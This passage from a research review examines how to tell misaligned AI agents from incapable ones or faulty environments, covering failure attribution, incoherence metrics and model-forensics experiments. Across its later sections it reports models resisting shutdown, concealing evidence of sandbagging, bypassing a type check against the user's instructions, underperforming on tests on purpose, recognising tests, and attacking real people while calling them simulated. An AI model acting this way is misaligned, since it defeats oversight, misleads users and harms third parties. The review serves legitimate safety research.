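*ReCast* groups the 18 error types of *Who&When Pro* under perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Most of these would count as incapacity. No group covers an agent that pursued a different goal, so an annotator would have to file deliberate deception under a group such as action or reasoning. Yang and colleagues' graphs have eight error mechanisms and a category for anything else, but an error's place in the graph depends on its effect, not on whether the agent intended it.

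Researchers have studied the boundary between agent and environment more directly. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines whether a failure on a software engineering benchmark came from the agent or from a defect in the task. This matters for training as well as diagnosis, because penalizing a model for failing a broken task teaches it the wrong thing. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). An automated judge called AutoTriage, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, reached about 0.83.

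This contrasts with the disagreement over failure-inducing steps, and much of the difference is probably because running a test can often confirm a defect in a programming task. An investigator of the sales report can similarly query D or inspect its logs. No equally simple check shows whether R knew that its figure was false, and evidence on that question has come mainly from experiments that change an agent's situation. When attributing a failure from logs, it would be sensible to determine first whether the environment caused it, then leave motive open unless the trace contains direct evidence.

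### Conflicts without a logical model

Formal diagnosis has also returned, in a form that does not require anyone to describe the system in logic. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use a language model in place of Reiter's consistency checker. Their method, QXR, takes a collection of claims in ordinary language and tries to keep as many as possible without contradiction:

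1. It asks the model whether all the claims could be true together.
2. If not, it searches for a minimal conflict among them. It uses QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm that divides the claims in half and tests the halves separately and in combination.
3. It deletes a small hitting set, so that at least one claim from every conflict it has found is gone.
4. It repeats the process until the model finds no contradiction.

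Checking the claims only in pairs would miss some contradictions. For example, any two of the claims "the first figure is 40", "the second figure is 60" and "the two figures add up to 90" can be true together, but all three cannot.

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 factual claims with planted contradictions. Asked to repair each set in one go, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the valid claims in one collection. With QXR it kept 96%, and nearly all the claims it kept were valid. On another collection, however, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR. None of the tests involved agents, and applying the method to them is not straightforward, because a claim can contradict the others even when the agent that made it did its job.

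The objective would also need to change. Suppose we add a fourth claim, from R's file, that the second figure is 50. There are now two minimal conflicts, one between 50 and 60 and one between 40, 60 and 90. The ledger's 60 is in both, so deleting it is the smallest repair. The remaining set of claims is consistent but wrong. He and colleagues warn that consistency does not guarantee truth, and suggest penalizing the deletion of claims from reliable sources more heavily. This is essential in a pipeline, because one early mistake may reappear in the work of every later agent and outnumber the original record.

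### What an unreliable judge does to the guarantees

If the model's judgements are always right, He and colleagues can prove that the claims QXR keeps are consistent. If the model is unreliable, they can prove only that the final set contains none of the conflicts QXR found. Some of those conflicts may not have been real, and QXR may have missed others. The search also assumes that adding claims never removes a contradiction, but a language model may call three claims inconsistent and then accept the same three in a longer list.

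Suppose such a judge supplies the conflicts for Reiter's method. The sales report has the minimal conflicts {D, R, A, W} and {D, R, K}, so its minimal diagnoses are {D}, {R}, {A, K} and {W, K}. If the judge also reports a false conflict, {A, W}, every diagnosis must include A or W, and the minimal ones become the six pairs that combine A or W with D, R or K. If D alone was at fault, the list no longer includes the correct diagnosis, {D}.

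False conflicts are more serious than missed ones, at least if the investigator treats the list as complete. If A and K both failed and the judge misses {D, R, K}, she can still find A but may overlook K, just as she might when K's contract was too weak. She should ask the judge to explain each conflict and verify it by hand before using it to clear any agent.

If the judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 20 judgements are all right is only 36%. Asking each question several times and taking a majority vote would help if the errors were independent, but the same model may well make the same mistake every time. He and colleagues used one call per question in their experiments, and suggest that a mixture of different models might be more robust.

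### Failures that belong to the team

Another safeguard is to let the judge say that it cannot tell. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) applies this to a team's rules for sharing information, which cover who receives what, which evidence counts, how the team updates its shared records, and whether it carries out its decisions. Such a rule may fail even when every agent reasons well from what it receives.

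For each rule, Han writes a diagnostic contract that specifies what a violation is and which records could prove one. A violation is supported if every run that fits the records breaks the rule, ruled out if none does, and unknown otherwise. Bollig defines an observer's knowledge in the same way. Removing records can therefore turn a verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it.

In one of Han's examples, a team has to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports, each with a weight of 2, support BETA. Two reports, each with a weight of 3, support DELTA, but they are copies of the same story and should count once. BETA should win by 4 to 3. The step that admits evidence wrongly counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The team still answered BETA because the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication. Anyone who investigates only failed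 runs would miss this error.

When Han deliberately broke the rule for admitting evidence, the team still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 cases. A language model given no examples identified 26% of the broken rules from the team's public outputs and 63% from the team's internal records. With a generic prompt, its answers were often more certain than the records justified, but including the contracts in the prompt largely prevented this.

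The improvement did not carry over reliably to other systems. Removing irrelevant records should leave a verdict unchanged. It did in all 287 valid comparisons on Han's benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 on a workflow that other developers had built. Han's contracts also detect only whether a rule was broken, not whether the rule was a bad one. In the sales pipeline, K follows its rule even when it approves a report that matches a wrong file, so a contract based on that rule would find no violation.

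A team can also fail because no agent takes responsibility for a check. In humans, psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where each person does less because others could act. Liu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in teams with a shared message pool, where every agent can see that the work needs checking but checking it may be no agent's job. In one of their runs, a team was building a file transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files, but the tester added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

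The earliest-step convention handles this badly. If any of four agents could have run the missing check, correcting any one of them would have saved the run, but the convention blames whichever had the first opportunity. Replacing that agent with a more capable one may not help if the new agent also expects another to do the check. Assigning the check to a named agent is more promising, much like giving shared state an owner in *Global Coherence*. But the investigator should first look at what the agents wrote. An agent that saw the problem and assumed another agent would deal with it needs a clearer role, whereas one that hid the problem would still be a risk after the check was assigned.

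## 2026: separating consistent from erratic failure by repeated runs

The log of one run does not show whether R would save 50 again if the company repeated the task. One might expect an agent with a fixed unintended goal to fail the same way each time, and a confused agent to fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They asked whether very capable AI systems would fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess", whose actions further no goal.

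### Bias, variance and incoherence

They give one model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model repeatedly on different data. Here the model stays fixed, and the differences between runs come from random sampling of its output and, on multiple-choice tests, from changing the examples in the prompt.

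The error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions q:

error-incoherence = Σ Variance(q) / Σ Error(q)

The share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average. Because it is a share, it can rise while the total error falls.

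Suppose the correct second figure in the ledger is 60, and we measure R's error as the squared distance from it:

| What R saves | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in every run | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 in half the runs, 70 in the rest | 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 in half the runs, 60 in the rest | 55 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 50 in one run in ten, 60 in the rest | 59 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |

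In the last two rows R makes only one kind of mistake, but its incoherence is 0.5 and 0.9. In general, if R makes the same mistake in a fraction p of its runs and is otherwise right, its incoherence is 1 − p. A rare failure therefore counts as almost entirely incoherent, even if it is identical every time. An investigator should also count how many of the failed runs contain the same wrong answer. If R sometimes saves 50 but never any other wrong figure, the failures probably have a common cause.

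### Longer runs and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI risk. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly measured error using probabilities instead of squared distances, but other versions of the measure gave similar results.

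The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were more incoherent but about as accurate.

The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests this could be a property of the questions. A short plausible argument may support only one or two answer options, while a longer one can support more, whichever model is answering. This is a reasonable objection to conclusions about what makes models erratic. It matters less to an investigator, who can expect scattered errors in long runs under either explanation and shouldn't infer much from them.

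The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors were more incoherent.

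RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. For example, it fell in four of five groups of questions for the Gemma 3 models. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" in their revised summary, which seems right.

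Incoherence can help the company choose a repair even when its cause is unknown. On one science test, averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. The company could similarly run R five times and keep the most common figure. This would help if R misread the table occasionally, but not if it did so every time. Repeated runs are also impractical for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

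### What a consistent error can mean

Hägele and colleagues equate failures dominated by bias with "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". In a pipeline this step is unsafe, because each of the three explanations can produce either pattern:

| Explanation | Same error every time | Errors that come and go or vary |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | R understates the figure in every run to keep the total low | R understates it only when a check seems unlikely, or varies its errors to avoid notice |
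| Incapacity | R always reads the wrong column | R guesses, or loses track of its instructions in a long run |
| Environment failure | D always returns the same stale figure | D times out in some runs |

RobertM's main objection concerns the first column. The smallest models in the optimiser experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the right path, and nobody would call them misaligned. RobertM writes that "bias stemming from a lack of ability" is different from bias that stems from "a lack of propensity". Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself produce a tendency to behave in a certain way, and asked whether RobertM meant "intention". But he agreed that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. Diagnosis depends on intention, which the measure cannot detect because it uses only outcomes.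 Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even an agent's complete behaviour is compatible with many goals.

The paper further divides bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. But a missing skill and a wrongly learned goal would both appear in the model's deviation. So would a stale database, unless the investigator measured its effect separately.

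The second column is also hard to interpret. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. RobertM thinks such an agent could look friendly and incoherent while researchers are measuring it. Both can be true, depending on which runs the measurement includes. If R understates sales only in the one run in ten that nobody checks, its incoherence over all runs is 0.9, but there may be no error to measure in the checked runs. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that randomising is often the best strategy in a game, so a skilled player may have high variance too.

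Critics have also objected that the variance term combines failures that need different repairs. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, or fail to look up a fact it could have found with one query. It may also have learned conflicting values and resolve the conflict differently on each run. One could try to separate these cases by repeating the lost information just before the decision, then by giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. If the failure persists after both changes, bad values become more likely, but so do a missing skill and a broken tool.

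In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author distinguished this from similarity between errors within a single transcript, which the study did not measure. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", which makes the claim clearer but does not separate the causes of the variance. Hägele and colleagues describe studying complex incoherent behaviour in natural settings as an open problem.

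Repeated runs are more informative if the investigator holds part of the pipeline fixed. Let X be the figure that R saves. Its variance splits into a part that remains when D's reply is fixed and a part that comes from changes in the reply:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | reply)] + Var(E[X | reply])

Suppose D returns 60 in half the runs and 50 in the rest, and R copies each reply accurately. The variance is 25, and all of it comes from the second term. If the investigator records one of D's replies and gives it to R in every run, the variance falls to zero, which rules out R as its source. For a consistent error, she can give R a reply she knows is correct. If R still saves 50, the fault is in R, but she does not yet know whether R was unable to read the figure or unwilling to report it.

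### Alignment as finding out what the user wants

Other studies from 2026 measure alignment separately from capability, often by first checking whether the agent can do a task when it has all the information it needs. They mostly use "alignment" to mean working out what the user wants, which an agent can fail to do even when it has no goal that conflicts with the user's.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, illustrates the design. With complete information, four models solved between 86% and 91% of its database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing details, they solved between 5% and 39%. Both conditions use the same underlying tasks, so a lack of database skill cannot explain most of the drop.

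In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) treat alignment as identifying the user's intended task through conversation before starting work. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information, here about the user's intention.) They replaced clear requests with vague ones. For instance, a simulated user who wanted a particular toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the model ranked 15 candidate tasks, one of them correct. When they decided to start work, the 14 models ranked the correct task first in an average of 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of those about professional work and 32% of those about command-line tasks.

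Dai and colleagues then asked how much of the difference between models came from capability. They used each model's score on the fully specified tasks as the measure of capability, and the final rank of the correct task as the measure of alignment:

| Benchmark | Explained by capability | Explained by a separate component |
|---|---|---|
| GDPVal (professional work) | 43% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 50% | 39% |

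The evidence for the separate component is weaker on GDPVal, where its p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The shopping tasks also support a separate component, since all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the fully specified version, but their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These percentages describe variation between models, whereas Hägele and colleagues study variation between runs of one model. The 39% figure is also not the share of failures caused by misalignment. The separate component seems to be largely a communication skill. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of human conversations with the simulated shopper, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could infer the right product from good answers, but they had not asked the questions that would produce those answers. In the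 sales pipeline, an R that never asks whether the company wants gross or net figures would score badly on this component.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, study agents that work in a computer terminal. To them, alignment means using relevant information found during the work while ignoring irrelevant instructions. They removed a necessary detail from each user's request and put it somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a code comment, next to an unrelated instruction. Their alignment score is

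T = U × R

where U is how often an agent solves a task after seeing the missing detail, counting only tasks it can solve with complete instructions, and R (here a score, not the retriever) is how often it ignores the unrelated instruction after seeing it.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar capability, solving 73% and 70% of the original tasks. But GPT-5.5's alignment score was only 23%, against 72% for Claude. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at using the missing detail (85% against 77%), but it ignored only 27% of the unrelated instructions, while Claude ignored 94%.

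A low score need not indicate a contrary goal, as one of the tasks shows. The agents had to recover a damaged database, and a nearby note contained an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version. In its reasoning, Claude identified the note as "not from the user", while GPT-5.5 treated it as another requirement of the task. If its reasoning is accurate, GPT-5.5 was trying to do what the user wanted but misunderstood what that included. An agent that recognised the note as irrelevant and obeyed it anyway would get the same score.

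Simply blocking such instructions is not a good fix. Mavali and colleagues tested a filter that reduced how often GPT-5.4 mini followed the unrelated instructions from 65% to 3%, but the model's task success fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed information the model needed.

### An audit of 100 failed episodes

Sometimes the user does not know all the requirements either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "outcome alignment" as the ability to infer those requirements from the project and meet them. In its main example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. The payment records show that customers have usually been charged before the timeout, so a simple retry would charge them twice.

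The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol met all five on its first submission in 64% of the tasks when given complete instructions, but in 11% when given partial instructions, although it could have found the missing requirements in the project. The success rates of the other seven frontier models fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points.

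The paper also includes an audit of 100 failed episodes from 12 models, all with partial instructions. Each episode has one primary failure mode:

| Primary failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a documented rule with its own | 25 |
| A test showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the underlying rule | 11 |
| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
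| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent's behaviour collapsed, for example into repeating the same call | 24 |

Liu and colleagues group the first five, which make up 72 of the 100, as failures to use evidence. Collapse is fairly clear evidence of incapacity, and it was much more common in the small open models, accounting for 14 of 18 episodes. The others are harder to classify. An agent that leaves a violation unfixed after a test has shown it may have overlooked the output, misunderstood it or decided to ignore it. The audit doesn't categorize what the agent knew, so it can't be used to estimate how often misalignment occurs. The tasks also include an environment failure by design, because every agent started with incomplete instructions.

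When the simulated user reported a problem, the agents failed to fix it within two further submissions in 40% of cases. The same models met 84% of the requirements behind these problems when complete instructions stated them from the start. So many of the failures came from difficulty working out the rule behind a reported problem, not from inability to do the work.

The company could make the same comparison by telling R exactly which row and column contain the second figure. If R then saves 60, it may previously have lacked that information. But R might also save 60 if it had been understating sales on purpose, because the clearer instruction would make a wrong figure harder to excuse. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator would again need to change only what R stands to gain from a wrong figure.

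## 2025 and 2026: testing motives by changing the situation

Since 2025, researchers have tested the motives of real models by changing part of a situation and running it again. An early example concerns models that seemed to resist being shut down. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish, which looked like a drive to survive.

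### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined the behaviour in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They noticed that the task gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two conflicting instructions. Gemini had to submit answers to all the problems, but it couldn't if the machine shut down first. They varied how clearly the prompt ranked these instructions, and counted a run as compliant only if Gemini asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

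| What the user told Gemini | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The 7% figure overstates Gemini's defiance, because in many of the other runs Gemini only tried to save its work or submit early. But in some runs it renamed or tried to disable the shutdown script, even though the user had told it to allow a shutdown. Its reasoning in the non-compliant runs was about finishing the task or keeping its progress.

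A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced replacement. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, which would make this an environment failure. They do not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argue that this experiment is too noisy to measure one.

Their result holds only for some models and wordings. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced resistance but did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, some of which interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

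A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model that obeys a clear order may still have a reason to avoid shutdown. It may see that staying on would help it reach its goals, but give more weight to the order. One of the investigators replied that a narrower explanation is enough to account for the results, in which staying on helps with this particular task and the model has no general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answered that this narrow reasoning is the worry, because it applies to so many tasks. They largely agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what it implies for more capable models.

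### From reading to testing

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also advised the work on model forensics by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues. *Model Incrimination*, their 2026 conference paper, uses six environments in which models do something alarming. Its protocol has two stages, generating hypotheses and testing them, which in practice involve four steps:

1. Read the model's reasoning in many runs and list the motives that could explain its behaviour.
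2. Work out what each motive predicts in a different situation.
3. Change the prompt or the environment accordingly, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Look for agreement between tests that do not share the same weaknesses.

Aditya and Gerson investigated a case in which two independent tests supported the same explanation. DeepSeek R1 found a note in which a previous instance of itself admitted making a maths test too easy so that no one could accurately assess the model for use in weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the note in 47% of runs, but in only 7% if the note came from an employee. In a separate test, Aditya and Gerson repeatedly removed sentences about the previous instance from R1's reasoning as R1 generated it, which reduced concealment from 47% to 33%. Both results suggest that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier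 self.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when the prompt no longer suggested that the model consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results with planted false and defamatory claims about Anthropic, and made up different results because it took the planted text for an attack. These cases show that an action alone is poor evidence of motive, but the list was compiled to make that point, so it can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is benign.

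### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

In one of the six environments, the user asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of value) to a software library, and then to commit a small file. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, but bypassing it would violate the user's instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

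The investigators first tested whether the workaround was deliberate. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the situation in the third person, it should sometimes say to leave the errors alone, but it never did. An agent unable to fix many errors might also use the workaround less when there were fewer, but Kimi fixed all of them in other runs.

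They then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of the workaround, assuming that it would try to hide the workaround if it knew. They let Kimi choose between a broad review of its work, which would reveal the workaround, and a narrow one, which would not. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after using the workaround than after fixing the errors.

This result is inconclusive because Kimi may have recognised the test, failed to understand which review would expose it, or been willing to cut a corner but not to hide it. Suppose the test had a probability c of revealing that Kimi knew the user would disapprove, if it did know, and that Kimi would never appear to hide anything if it was innocent. A negative result then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − c, so the odds fall tenfold if c is 0.9 but only by a fifth if c is 0.2. Nobody knows c for this test.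 The investigators conclude that Kimi was lazy, but they found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

One could estimate c by running the test on a model known to be hiding something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also suggests using pairs of models that take the same bad action for different reasons. In a payment task, for example, one model deliberately sends money to an address that differs from the right one by a single letter. The other does the task honestly, but the investigators edit its records to show the wrong address throughout. A good method should identify only the first model as misaligned, since the second model's mistake is an environment failure.

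### Kimi K2.5 and the funding email

Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. In the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi disclosed its concerns in the email. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance with something unremarkable, Kimi never disclosed any concerns.

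Kimi's reasoning mentioned ethics, the law and the investors' interests, among other things. Aditya and Gerson changed the situation to weaken these reasons:

| Change | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| A legal assessment finds the work lawful | 56% |
| Investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| The prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
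| The ethical content is gone | 35% |
| Several of the main reasons are gone together | about 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect but was not the only cause. The country had little apparent effect until Aditya and Gerson removed several other reasons to disclose, including a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself. Moving the company to Sweden then cut disclosure from 19% to 3%. They infer that the country matters only when Kimi has no misrepresentation to object to.

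Some of this masking could be simple arithmetic. Suppose that each reason i has an independent chance pᵢ of prompting a disclosure. Then

P(no disclosure) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Changing the country raised the rate of non-disclosure from 35% to 41% in the original version and from 81% to 97% in the version with fewer reasons. Both changes imply a p of about 0.15 for the country, so the same influence can change the rate by 6 points in one version and 16 in the other. In a version that kept the cue about misrepresentation, however, the rate rose only from 82% to 87%, which implies a p of about 0.06. This lower value could reflect a real interaction or just noise. Either way, a small effect in the original situation does not show that a factor is unimportant.

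How often Kimi disclosed its concerns also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. This is plausible, but the rate for landlords may also be low because a company's clients are a less natural topic for an email to a landlord.

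Kimi's explanations depended on how it was asked. When asked to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in every run with a disclosure, the law in 97% of those runs and ethics in 84%, but it put human rights first when asked to rank its motives. That ranking fits the experimental results better.

Even a good explanation of Kimi's motives does not settle whether this was misalignment. Kimi knowingly acted against the wishes of the user, who wanted a compelling pitch, but its developer might still want it to refuse to mislead investors.

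### How far this matches formal diagnosis

Model forensics has a counterpart for several parts of the method of de Kleer and Williams, but each match is incomplete:

| Model forensics | Formal diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A possible motive | A behavioural mode | A component is in one mode at a time, but an agent can have several motives at once |
| A change to the prompt or environment | A probe | The change may affect things the investigator meant to hold fixed |
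| Several causes that mask one another | Multiple faults | The causes need not be faults, and they change how often something happens |
| Agreement between tests | A probability for each diagnosis | Investigators usually judge the agreement informally |

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines intent in a way that fits this approach well. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is fixed in advance. If GPT-4 tells a user having a heart attack to call an ambulance, but gives different advice when one is already on the way, then by this definition it intended the user to call. The investigator used the same idea earlier when she fixed the later target for R, the retriever in the invented sales pipeline.

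Conflict sets are harder to define for motives. A normal adder cannot produce 90 from 40 and 60, but an ethical Kimi can stay silent in some runs and a lazy one can fix every error. Because a single run rarely rules out a motive, the investigator has to compare rates across runs instead of finding contradictions. The list of motives also comes largely from the model's own reasoning. If the real motive never appears there, nobody may think to test it, so it is worth keeping an "unknown" mode.

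The changes also need checking, because a change may fail to remove the factor completely or may alter another factor by accident. After removing the ethical content from the funding email, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi to justify its edits again. Kimi no longer mentioned human rights, but it still gave ethical reasons in 26% of runs, so the drop from 65% to 35% may understate the effect of ethics. *Position* argues more broadly that many misalignment studies lack the controls needed to separate the behaviour of interest from simpler explanations.

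### Clearing a model too soon

Investigators who choose the wrong tests can also miss misalignment. In one environment, documentation describes what will happen to a model's deployment if it scores too well on a maths test. DeepSeek R1 often underperformed because it read this as an instruction. Aditya and Gerson reduced the behaviour by making the files less confusing, and reported that the same changes also reduced it in o3.

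A researcher who had studied o3 in a similar setting objected that this would wrongly clear the model. In the earlier study, which used many more variations, neither following instructions nor pleasing an assumed grader fully explained o3's underperformance. o3 seemed to be at least partly trying to avoid consequences for its deployment or to keep its capabilities. The researcher added that an investigator can almost always find some combination of changes that makes bad behaviour disappear, and then say that the model was confused.

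The investigators replied that they had not searched for any change that worked. Each change addressed only confusion, and none told the model not to underperform. They had also developed the changes on R1 before trying them on o3. But they accepted that they had not investigated o3 rigorously, that their remark could mislead readers, and that they should have discussed the earlier findings.

Targeted changes are better than an open-ended search, but they don't fully answer the objection. Suppose a model underperforms in 40% of runs when the documentation is ambiguous and the model has something to gain, and in 2% otherwise. Clarifying the documentation cuts the rate to 2%, which suggests confusion. But the rate also falls to 2% if the documentation stays ambiguous and the gain is removed, which suggests a motive. The higher rate depends on both conditions, just as the failure in the sales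 pipeline depended on both the timeout and the willingness to invent a figure. An investigator who runs only the first test will blame the documentation and miss the motive.

### What an agent knows while it is working

Sometimes an agent answers correctly about a situation and then acts as if it didn't know the answer. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test while describing them as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had made an honest mistake.

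On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators took the summary from just before a key action and added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, using simulated tools so it could do no harm, or asked it about the target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but even with 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

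Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the target was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the investigators found supported the conclusion that let it continue. Less capable Claude models gave fewer such reasons, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task, but say that their evidence about its origin in training is indirect.

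This case falls between misalignment and a mistake. Shah and colleagues would probably count it as misalignment, because the system could recognise the harm. Under the narrower definition, the classification depends on whether the model's answer to a direct question shows what it knew while it was working. The same doubt applies to the test in which Kimi said in the third person that the errors should be fixed, since it might have believed something different during the task.

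A more general objection is that models may not have stable motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that one part of a model might drive an action while another represents it as wrong. *Position* adds that a model's outputs often follow cues in the prompt and incentives from training instead of stable convictions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* responds by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across many situations. This definition is enough for predicting what a model will do and choosing a repair, but it leaves open whether the model acted knowingly.

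### Tests that agents recognise

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares this to malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects analysis. The argument requires only that the agent can notice signs of a test and respond to them, not that it has a stable goal.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that only notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures. The second is more worrying because it can change the specific behaviour being tested. In the funding-email experiments, Kimi mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved nearly the same in those runs as in the others. The researchers excluded those runs, but doing so cannot remove runs in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

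The two kinds of awareness can bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks nothing is real may take harmful actions it would otherwise avoid, while one that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer Claude models also recognised the purpose of the test much more often, so the investigators could not attribute the improvement to better alignment. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the experiments that used edited summaries because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

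Aonzo and colleagues recommend repeating a test with different tools, delays and logging, and reporting the worst result. This makes it harder for an agent to rely on one sign that it is being tested, but a capable agent may find others.

### Incidents that cannot be repeated

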